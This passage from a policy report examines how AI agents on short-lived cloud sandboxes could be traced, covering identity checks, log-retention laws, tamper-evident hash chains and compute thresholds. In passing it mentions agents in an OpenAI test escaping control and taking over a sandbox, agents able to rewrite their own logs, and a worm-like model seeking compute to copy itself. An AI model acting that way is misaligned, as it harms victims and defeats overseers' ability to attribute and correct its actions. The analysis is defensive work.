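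The estimate counts only the staff time that US companies would spend on compliance, not the customers they might lose. Commenters in 2021 warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, particularly if the US government could order their accounts closed. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the draft would harm a wide range of companies and internet users and ultimately US national security. The security argument is plausible, because when an attacker moves to an uncooperative provider, that provider holds the evidence. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, shared the government's aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed solutions would be ineffective.

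The department replied to some of this in the draft. Providers could fit their procedures to their size and risks, small resellers could borrow a larger company's procedures, and anyone could apply for an exemption. The department refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that attackers would then use them. I think it was right, because an operator looking for disposable machines would soon find out which resellers did not check identities.

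The department did not estimate the benefits because it lacked the data. It pointed out that attacks are costly and that much of the economy depends on cloud services. This shows that the problem is expensive, but not that identity checks would reduce it. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how many attackers the checks would identify or deter, and neither side supplied one.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but recommended delaying the reports on AI training until allies had agreed to complementary rules. Their advice makes sense for identity checks too, since customers have less reason to leave US providers if allied countries require the same checks. But allies may be hard to persuade. Allison and Triolo cite a group of French experts who told President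 Macron that the US plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" in AI.

### Checking at sign-up or checking later

A provider that checks every customer's identity at sign-up has a name on file before the customer creates a machine, however short-lived the machine is. But the provider knows least about the customer at sign-up, and a check at that point cannot detect if someone later steals the account.

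A provider can instead let most customers sign up with an email address and a card, and investigate those who spend a lot or behave oddly. This spares customers such as a student in Nairobi an identity check, and it can catch a hijacked account because the account's behaviour changes. However, the investigation may come too late when machines are short-lived. If a warning comes after ten minutes and staff look at it an hour later, the machines may be gone and the customer may never sign in again. The provider can still freeze the account and preserve its records, but it can no longer expect the customer to supply a passport.

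Identity checks triggered by spending work especially poorly for agents. If a small instance costs five cents an hour, an operator who keeps a hundred of them running for six hours would pay $30, however often the agent replaced them. A threshold low enough to flag that operator would also flag a large share of ordinary customers. A trigger based on the number of machines an account creates would work no better, because AI developers create sandboxes by the million.

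An account's behaviour is a more promising trigger for stricter checks. A provider can detect, without reading the customer's memory, that a new account is scanning thousands of strangers' servers, because the traffic crosses the provider's network. The best approach combines a light check for everybody with a stricter one for accounts that behave suspiciously. The US draft partly allowed for this by letting providers match their checks to risk and requiring them to re-verify customers periodically.

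Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls on governments to expand "risk-based" checks at several points in the AI industry. Providers would identify customers who obtain "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk capabilities, find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for later signs of compromise, evasion or serious misuse. Countries would agree on common triggers for closer checks and on minimum standards for verifying customers and their owners, so that malicious customers could not choose the country with the weakest checks. *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, from the news desk of the IT firm KBY Technologies, adds that Microsoft modelled the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and would include intermediaries. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027, but KBY Technologies relays press reports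 that such bills would probably be vetoed.

Monitoring for compromised accounts addresses a weakness that sign-up checks can't fix, and common standards would reduce the number of lax foreign providers. But the frontier-scale compute threshold leaves out nearly all the agents discussed here, since even a hundred rented sandboxes relaying an attack would fall far below it. Another of Microsoft's proposals would do more for attribution by giving every agent a distinct identity, an accountable owner and independently verifiable records of what it did. This could link an action to a responsible person and not merely to a billing account, but only among operators who complied, and malicious operators would not.

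Smith's reasons are mostly about China and open-weight models. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), which draws on Reuters, presents the plan as part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by US rivals. Lawmakers are asking whether Chinese companies can rent computing power they cannot buy. Smith also argues that screening would add a layer of protection around open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, but many users still need a cloud provider's hardware to run or adapt it.

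Microsoft has a commercial interest in the outcome. The News International notes that open-weight models bring business to cloud providers by spreading demand for computing beyond a few large AI developers. Screening the customers who use these models would therefore be much better for Microsoft than restricting the models. Microsoft also says it already makes risk-based checks on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models, so a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. However, Microsoft proposes that larger providers share their tools with smaller ones.

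Strict screening could also cost Microsoft money. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, is on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models, in a market that OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve directly. The risk to Microsoft as a whole is limited because China brings in very little of its revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft China is now 1.5% of revenue, and 15 offices gone*). Microsoft already knows who ByteDance is, so a rule about such a customer would settle whether Microsoft may serve it, whereas the victim of an agent on a rented sandbox needs to find out who ran the agent.

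## Which records must be kept, and who may obtain them?

A verified name in a customer file helps an investigator only if another record connects the deleted instance to that customer. No US federal or EU-wide law requires cloud providers in general to keep such a record for a minimum time, though some national laws do, including India's. Several laws let police order a provider to preserve the record or hand it over, but only while it still exists.

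### Creating, retaining and handing over a log

A "logging requirement" can mean any of three duties. A company may have to create a log by recording certain events as they happen, retain the log for a set period, or disclose it to someone with a legal right to see it.

A company can meet one of these duties without giving an investigator any useful records. Suppose police ask the reseller in the price-checking job who held an address on 3 March. If the reseller must disclose its logs but need not retain them, it may have deleted them in April. If it must retain its logs for a year but can choose what goes into them, those logs may not include addresses. And if the police come from a country whose orders don't bind the reseller, it can refuse to share even a complete log.

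An authority can partly make up for short retention by telling the company to preserve particular records, then completing the paperwork needed to read them. This can't recover records the company has already deleted.

### The minimum record

Six fields are enough to trace a deleted instance to an account. The table uses invented values to show how the reseller might record them for the freelancer's sandbox.

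| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it | Customer content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address lease | 203.0.113.7, ports 20000 to 20999, from 06:00:02 to 06:12:09 | Get from the victim's log to one instance | None |
| Creation and deletion times | Instance 51, created 06:00:01, deleted 06:12:10 | Check that the instance existed during the attack | None |
| Credential | Key 4471, used through role 9, account 8820 | Get from the instance to an account | None, if the record has the key's number and not the key itself |
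| Image identifier | Image 19c4 | Find other instances that started from the same disk template | None in the identifier, but plenty in the image |
| Parent job | Job 77 | Find the script or agent that requested the instance, and its other instances | None in a number, but possibly some in a name |
| Synchronised time | Within 0.1 seconds of a reference clock | Rule out the customers who held the address before and after | None |

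The record contains no prompts, files or web pages as long as the provider uses ID numbers it generated itself. Names that customers choose are riskier, because a name like "layoffs-march" can reveal what a job is about. Even without any content, the record is about an identifiable customer, so keeping it reduces that customer's privacy.

The image identifier is the least reliable way to link accounts, because thousands of unrelated customers use the standard images that providers supply. Two accounts that start machines from the same custom image, however, are probably connected.

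The port numbers matter when a reseller runs many sandboxes on one virtual machine, because the sandboxes may all share its address. The cloud provider's records then identify the virtual machine, but only the reseller can tell which sandbox made a connection. If the reseller gives each sandbox its own block of ports, it needs only one log entry for that sandbox's whole life. Otherwise it has to log every connection, which takes far more space.

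Keeping the minimum record would take little storage. One unit of DeepSeek's system serves 3 million sandboxes a day. At an assumed 500 bytes per sandbox, their records would take up 1.5 gigabytes a day, or about 550 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary disk.

*Logs for Effective Threat Hunting*, guidance from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, recommends logging virtual machines and containers "that are rapidly spun up or down", but providers don't have to follow it.

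### What the law requires

| Law | When it applies | What it requires | Does it bind a cloud provider hosting an unknown party's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Creating logs of high-risk AI systems and retaining them for at least six months | No |
| US memorandum M-26-14, which replaced M-21-31 | Since 22 May 2026 | Creating logs of federal agencies' systems and retaining them for a year | Only for systems it runs for an agency |
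| US Stored Communications Act | In force, passed in 1986 | Preserving and disclosing existing records | Yes, if it serves the public |
| US CLOUD Act | In force, passed in 2018 | Disclosing records wherever the provider stores them | Yes, if it is under US jurisdiction |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Since 18 August 2026 | Preserving and disclosing existing records across borders | Usually, if it serves the EU |
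| UN Cybercrime Convention | 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it | States must give their authorities powers to preserve and demand records | Only through national law |

EU cybersecurity rules also require cloud providers to log activity on their own systems, synchronise their clocks and protect the logs from tampering (Implementing Regulation 2024/2690). But each provider chooses how long to keep these logs, and the rules are meant to protect the provider's systems, not to identify its customers.

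The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that supply these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, Mishcon de Reya). The same minimum applies to "deployers", the organisations that use the systems at work (*Article 26*, European Commission).

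These duties would rarely help to trace an agent. "High-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, so a price-checking or coding agent would not normally count. The Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and renting out a sandbox does not make a cloud company a provider. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so it probably does not cover a test like OpenAI's. Even the most detailed list of required records in Article 12, which applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, includes the start and end of each use but no network address or cloud account.

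The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

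The White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31 to US federal agencies in August 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, when many of them could not tell investigators what had happened on their networks. It required agencies to keep logs for 12 months in searchable form and another 18 months in slower storage, according to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31*. Vought (2026) rescinded it on the office's behalf in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, arguing that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither practical nor worth the cost for most agencies.

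The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. It is not quite consistent, because the last maturity level agencies must reach requires only three months of searchable logs. Barmettler (2026) reports in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that the deadlines run from 20 August 2026, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA published its technical guidance. Agencies therefore have until early July 2027 to reach the last maturity level.

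The memorandum helps most when an agency is the victim. Agencies must log ports as well as addresses and synchronise their clocks to a traceable source, which removes two common causes of failed address lookups. They must also give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected break-in. Private companies can choose to do the same, and CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators to use its guidance as a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

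**The Stored Communications Act and the CLOUD Act.** A US government body can, without a court's permission, require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the requirement for another 90. This applies to communications services and companies that sell storage or processing to the public, so it probably would not cover a developer's own test machines.

The authority needs legal process to read the records, and the requirements are stricter for more revealing records. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, means of payment and "any temporarily assigned network address", which should cover the address lease. Other records about the account, probably including the image and the parent job, require a court order, and content generally requires a warrant.

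Under the CLOUD Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce records it controls even if it stores them in another country. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to US providers in cases of serious crime. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU was still negotiating one in June 2026 (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, 2026).

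Without an agreement, US law generally stops a provider from giving the content of communications directly to a foreign government, but it lets the provider volunteer records that contain no content. Keeping content out of the minimum record therefore protects privacy and may also let a foreign investigator get the record from a willing US provider without waiting for the US government.

The e-Evidence Regulation suits short-lived machines better than the other laws, because authorities in one EU country can send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. It applies wherever the provider stores the data (Orrick, *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence*, 2026). Denmark does not take part (McCann FitzGerald, *E-Evidence Regulation*).

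The provider normally has ten days to produce the records. According to Salgado and colleagues, this falls to eight hours when there is an imminent threat to life or safety, including one from an attack on critical infrastructure. Eight hours is still forty times the lifetime of the freelancer's sandbox, so even an emergency order would obtain only what remained after the sandbox was deleted. An authority can also order the provider to freeze the records for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

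The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) lets a prosecutor order the disclosure of subscriber details, and of data needed solely to identify a user, without a judge's approval. Identifying data includes internet addresses, ports and times if investigators request them only for that purpose. For other traffic data and for content, a judge must approve the order, and the offence must either carry a possible sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on computer systems.

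*EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force* lists cloud providers and hosting companies among the businesses the Regulation covers. Coverage is less certain for a service that only runs code, because the Regulation covers data processing services only if storage is a "defining component" of what the customer gets. A company selling sandboxes that erase everything after ten minutes might argue that storage doesn't meet that test. It would have a weaker case for excluding the internet addresses it assigns, because the Regulation separately covers services that assign them.

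In March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not fully adopted the directive accompanying the Regulation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Without those national laws, a provider may not have named a representative, and Salgado and colleagues warn that authorities may not know where to send an order. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* advises companies that a country's delay does not excuse them from complying. Fines can reach 2% of a provider's worldwide turnover. However, the Regulation does not require providers to retain any data, so a provider can still object that it does not have the data requested.

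The General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in October 2025. Countries that join must let their authorities order records frozen for up to 90 days and must run a contact point that answers other countries' requests at any hour. The Budapest Convention of 2001 already has similar rules for its members. The UN treaty could bring in countries that never joined the older one, which would help when an operator deliberately picks a host in one of them, but not when the host is in a country that joins neither.

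### What a private victim can do

Most of these powers belong to the authorities and concern crimes. An operator whose agent accidentally overloads a website may not have committed a crime, so the competitor in the price-checking job might have to go to court itself. In the US, it could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to the provider. In England, a court can order a company that was innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Either route can take weeks, and the provider may not be obliged to keep its logs in the meantime, even if the competitor writes to ask.

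When a developer loses control of its own test, the victim needs the developer's records more than a cloud provider's. A US company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. These rules make it riskier for a developer to delete its agents' transcripts after it learns what they did, but they don't protect transcripts that expire before anyone at the company notices.

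### Twenty days to notice, sixty days to ask

Suppose an agent breaks into a company on day 0 and the company notices on day 20. Police open a case, and their formal request takes 60 days to reach a foreign provider, arriving on day 80. A provider that keeps its logs for 30 days will have deleted the record 50 days earlier, but one that keeps them for 90 days will still have it for another ten days.

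A preservation request can rescue the case with the 30-day logs, but it has to arrive within ten days of discovery. More generally, let *d* be the days until discovery, *r* the days the formal request takes, *p* the days a preservation request takes, and *R* the retention period. The record survives if

$$d + r \le R \quad\text{or}\quad d + p \le R$$

In the second case, the freeze must also last until the formal request arrives.

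| Victim notices after | Provider keeps logs for 30 days | Provider keeps logs for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | A preservation request must arrive within 10 days | The formal request arrives in time |
| 45 days | Only longer retention would help | A preservation request must arrive within 45 days |
| 100 days | Only longer retention would help | Only longer retention would help |

A freeze can also expire before the formal request arrives. A 60-day freeze that starts on day 22 ends on day 82, only two days after the request is due. If the request is a week late, someone has to remember to extend the freeze before it ends.

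Resale makes the timing much worse. If the cloud provider takes ten days to answer the formal request, the investigator learns on day 90 that the customer was a reseller. The reseller's 30-day logs expired 60 days earlier, and its 90-day logs expire that day. The investigator could not have asked the reseller to preserve them sooner, because the investigator did not know it existed. A direct order like the EU's helps a good deal. If the authority sends it on day 22 and gets the reseller's name on day 32, it has 58 days to reach a reseller that keeps logs for 90 days, but is two days too late for one that keeps them for 30.

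By default, AWS keeps records of creation requests for 90 days, and OpenAI keeps prompts for 30. Jackson's *IT log and Record Retention* gives the example of a healthcare organisation that had only 90 days of AWS history when the attack on it had begun four months earlier. If an investigator had first learned of the May activity at Hugging Face from OpenAI's report, 30-day logs of that activity would already have been gone, and 90-day logs would have been expiring.

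Preservation is the better tool when the victim notices quickly and knows which company to ask, because it affects only the records in question. It fails when the victim notices late or when a company is hidden further along the chain. Keeping the minimum record for a year would cover many of those cases and take little storage, although courts have limited how far governments can require everybody's records to be kept.

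### Making a log hard to alter

A log is better evidence if an outsider can tell whether anybody has changed it. One way is a hash chain, which links together digests like the ones NIST recommends for log files. These short codes are also called hashes, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same code. In a chain, the computer calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code:

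$$h_1 = H(e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1, e_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2, e_3)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the *e*'s are the entries. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Calculated from | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:00:01, account 8820 creates instance 51 | Entry 1 | 7a1 |
| 2 | 06:00:02, instance 51 receives address 203.0.113.7 | 7a1 and entry 2 | c04 |
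| 3 | 06:12:10, account 8820 deletes instance 51 | c04 and entry 3 | e92 |

Suppose an intruder changes "instance 51" to "instance 52" in entry 2 to point the investigator at another customer. The code for entry 2 is then no longer c04. The code for entry 3 depends on the code for entry 2, so it changes too, and the chain no longer ends in e92.

The intruder can get around this by recalculating both codes and saving the new ones, which makes the altered chain consistent. Cutting off entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. The change can be detected only if somebody the intruder can't reach already has a copy of e92.

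For this reason, an agent must not be able to write to its own log or to the place where the latest code is stored. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on the relay host, so they could have rebuilt any chain stored only there. A log kept by the provider is safer because it is outside the instance.

Outside copies of the codes also guard against tampering by the company that keeps the log. If a developer sent the latest code to an auditor every minute during a test, it could not later rewrite the record unnoticed. The auditor would learn nothing useful about the test from the codes, as long as each entry included a random number that stopped anyone from guessing its text. The interval matters with short-lived machines because, if the developer sent codes only hourly, somebody could create a sandbox, use it for twelve minutes and rewrite its entries before the next code went out.

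M-26-14 directs agencies at its advanced level to hash their logs regularly "for veracity", but a hash chain, like a single digest, cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. It protects a falsified command or a wrong time as well as a correct one, and it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

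## Can rules on computing power reach agents that need little of it?

Rules on computing power can help identify the companies that train the largest models, and perhaps an operator who runs tens of thousands of agents at once. They will usually miss a single intrusion, because one rented server can do all the AI computing for it in about a day. The machines the agents act from may contain no AI chips.

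### Why chips attract regulators

Anyone can copy a model's parameters, but an AI chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Governments can count chips, and only a few companies design the best ones or own data centres that hold tens of thousands of them. Compute governance uses this bottleneck to regulate AI. The companies that rent out the chips act as intermediaries for the state, as airlines do when they check passengers' identities and banks do when they report suspicious payments.

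Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked this out for customers who train the most capable ("frontier") models. They would rather control rented chips than exported ones, because nobody can recall a chip after selling it, while a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and only a handful of models had reached that scale.
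2. The provider converts the chip-hours it bills into operations, so it doesn't need to see the customer's code or data.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and asks what the computing is for.
4. The provider watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, reports high-risk customers to the government, and records whom it served or refused.

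This idea draws on banking rules that required US banks to report large cash transactions. Banks largely ignored the requirement until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did "structuring", in which customers split their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same with computing power.

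Heim and colleagues later gave cloud providers four roles. The last column of the table applies them to agents.

| Role | What the provider does | Possible use against a harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Makes it harder to steal a model and run it elsewhere |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level data on each customer's computing | Links a large deployment to an account after an incident |
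| Verifier | Checks identities and some properties of the work | Confirms whether a customer trains models or only runs them |
| Enforcer | Restricts or cuts off customers | Shuts down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm |

Heim and colleagues had in mind work that costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Egan and Heim excluded inference, the running of a finished model, from their scheme. They also accepted that the scheme would miss smaller models that help with targeted hacking, because a threshold low enough to catch those would produce too much information to be useful.

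### Half a million times below the threshold

For each token it processes, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter (one that it uses for that token). Suppose a malicious operator's agents process a billion tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters:

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 2 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ operations, 500,000 times this estimate. The estimate leaves out the extra work of long prompts and the savings from reusing earlier results, but neither changes it by anything close to a factor of 500,000.

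Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A server with eight of them, running at a third of top speed, would finish the operator's job in 21 hours for about $330, assuming $2 per chip-hour. A rule that covered everybody who spends $330 on computing would also cover students and hobbyists. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be cheap because it would affect so few customers. Banks and other financial institutions have to check nearly every customer, and fighting financial crime cost them an estimated $40.7 billion in the US in 2022.

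Even the agents in OpenAI's July test would have fallen far short of the threshold. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had processed 10 million tokens on a model of this size, together they would have used 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/40,000 of the threshold.

The price-checking sandbox needs only an ordinary processor, because the model runs on AI chips in the vendor's data centre. A competitor who traces the traffic would therefore find a machine that rules on AI chips don't cover.

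A high threshold is more useful when a developer loses control of a test. Heim and colleagues would count a developer's own data centres, and they suggest extending the records to domestic customers, so a company like OpenAI would be on the government's list. With that list, an official could have asked each company to check its own tests when Hugging Face reported an intrusion by agents of unknown origin. The main benefit would come from a legal duty to answer, since anyone who follows AI could already name most of the companies.

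### Who may use the chips, and where they are

US export rules long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that these rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the chip controls in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also restricted exports of some models' weights. The restriction on weights covered only closed models, so it would not have kept anyone from downloading an open-weight one. The department stopped enforcing the framework that May and has now withdrawn most of it.

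A new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

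"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so it is harder to stay below the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, but a customer could still do so by renting from two unconnected companies.

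The rule gives data centres a reason to learn who ultimately owns their large customers, which would help with attribution. But the eight-chip server in the example is about 1% of the threshold, and a test based on a company's headquarters makes little sense for a lone hacker.

Congress may add to these controls through the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including three chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The three bills do not include a separate one on cloud providers, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

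| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; address Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
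| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June 2026 |

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

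Under the Chip Security Act, companies could verify a chip's location through inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chip. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking could help officials find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't identify the people using them, because an owner can rent a chip to a stranger for an hour without moving it from its registered data centre.

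These measures are part of a contest with China, which may make it harder to trace agents across borders. Heim and colleagues think that oversight has to be international, or AI work will move to countries with weaker rules. Beijing was already denouncing the chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing has little reason to make Chinese cloud providers join a US-led scheme.

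### Counting inference

A government could instead make companies keep records of customers who run models on a large scale. Cloud providers would count chip-hours and model vendors would count tokens. The number of agents that can run at once on a given number of chips is roughly

$$N = \frac{c\,s\,u}{2\,p\,t}$$

where *c* is the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, *u* the share of that speed they reach, *p* the number of active parameters, and *t* the tokens that each agent processes per second. With 760 H100s at a third of top speed, 100 billion active parameters and an assumed 50 tokens a second, *N* is about 25,000. On the same assumptions, the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test would have needed only 36 chips.

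A threshold of 760 chips would therefore catch only enormous groups of agents, and most of the customers it caught would be innocent, since a popular chatbot or translation service can use just as much computing. The cloud provider's records might also identify the wrong customer, because many of its largest inference customers are model vendors, and the operator appears only in the vendor's accounts. Counting tokens per account at the vendor would come closer to identifying the operator.

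Operators can split inference among companies much more easily than they can split training. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so dividing it among providers slows it down. Agents can mostly work separately, so an operator with 25,000 agents could run 2,500 through each of ten vendors, and each vendor would see only a tenth of the operation.

### Companies that host open-weight models

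An operator who uses an open-weight model often pays another company to run it. This host can keep the same evidence as any other model vendor. A law could require hosts to verify customers, keep the text of their sessions for a month and answer marker searches like those Chocron and colleagues propose. Heim and colleagues do not count companies that sell access to ready-made models as compute providers, but think some of the same roles could apply to these companies.

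The text of requests is a much better signal of misuse than chip-hours, but hosts would still misread it. Security researchers and attackers send similar requests, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse its attack logs. Hugging Face was able to run a model on its own hardware, but defenders who can't do that would have no model to use if hosts had to block every suspicious request. Requiring hosts to keep records would do less harm.

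Many hosts offer the same models, so an operator can send each request to a different host. But a harness like Codex would send each host the whole history so far, so this conceals less than giving each host a separate, harmless-looking task. The operator could also rent a server with AI chips and load its own copy of the model, which would leave the cloud provider with only a record of the chips and hours used.

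### Guessing the work from the bill

A cloud provider may be able to infer what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of chips, how they connect and how many hours they run. A large training run tends to keep many closely connected chips busy for weeks, while inference often rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think that billing and basic technical data are probably enough to recognise some kinds of work, such as training a frontier model, and to measure how much computing that work used. They do not think providers can yet verify finer details, such as which data went into a model, without access to the code and data.

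Recognising that a workload is inference doesn't reveal what the model is being used for. An agent that checks prices and one that steals passwords may use the chips in the same way.

Even an accurate classifier would flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which run malicious agents, and its classifier flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the others. It would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. A flag might justify a closer look at an account, but not automatic suspension.

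Classification is even harder when an operator splits its work among providers. An operator with a hundred sandboxes could rent five from each of twenty providers, and to each provider it would look like an ordinary customer. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Sharing lists of suspended customers

A provider that suspends a customer for misuse could warn the others. This would address splitting, because the other providers could act on what one discovered. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to identify customers who buy computing power in pieces. They warn that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, and they want the government to publish guidance. The Cloud Security Act would let providers report to the Commerce Department, which is different from warning one another.

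A shared list would also spread one provider's mistakes to the others. If Modal had suspended the customer whose sandbox OpenAI's agents took over, and other providers had copied the decision, an innocent company could have lost its cloud services everywhere. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing the stolen key or the intruder's sign-in address instead of the account holder's name. Each entry would need an expiry date because addresses are reassigned, and customers would need a quick way to appeal.

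An operator can avoid the list by using a different name and card with each provider. That costs more than reusing one identity, so the list would probably work best against people who attack repeatedly on a small budget. It would rarely stop the attack that got a customer listed, because the agents may finish it within hours.

### Would limits on chips limit the number of agents?

Supporters of compute governance can argue that every running agent needs a share of a chip, so controlling large deployments limits how many agents can run at once. On the assumptions above, a million agents would need about 30,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. This limit matters most for harms that require many agents, such as a scam that holds conversations with millions of people, and much less for a break-in that a few agents can carry out.

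A limit could also matter if agents ran without an operator. Egan and Heim consider a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power to copy itself. They want providers to check that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. An agent might still pass this check, but it would first have to steal an identity.

The main objection is that the same chips can run more agents as models become more efficient. If smaller models learn to do the same work, the limit rises quickly:

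| Active parameters | Agents on 760 H100s | H100s needed for 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 25,000 | 36 |
| 30 billion | 84,000 | 11 |
| 10 billion | 253,000 | 4 |

Egan and Heim recognise the same problem in training and would let the government lower the threshold as methods improve. For inference, lowering the threshold enough to reach agents that need little computing power would soon bring in ordinary businesses too.

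Operators can also avoid cloud providers altogether by using downloadable models. A small one can run on a desktop computer's graphics card, where rules on data centres don't apply. It will fail more often than a large model, but an operator may be able to tolerate failures. Even the small model in Chocron and colleagues' hacking tests solved roughly a third of its practice break-ins. The limit on the number of agents is therefore most convincing for work that only large models can do well.

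Some attackers use their victims' computing power instead of renting their own. In the ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, the agents used the victim's AI services. A record of large-scale inference would have listed the victim as the customer, and a limit on inference might have slowed the attack without identifying the attacker.

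## When is the operator or developer liable for what an agent did?

An operator who tells an agent to break into a computer commits the same crime as someone who breaks in by hand. If nobody wanted the break-in, the main US computer-crime law probably doesn't apply, because it punishes people who intended to get into the computer. The victim can still sue for negligence, but needs evidence of what the operator or developer did wrong, and that evidence may have been on a machine that no longer exists.

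### What prosecutors have to prove

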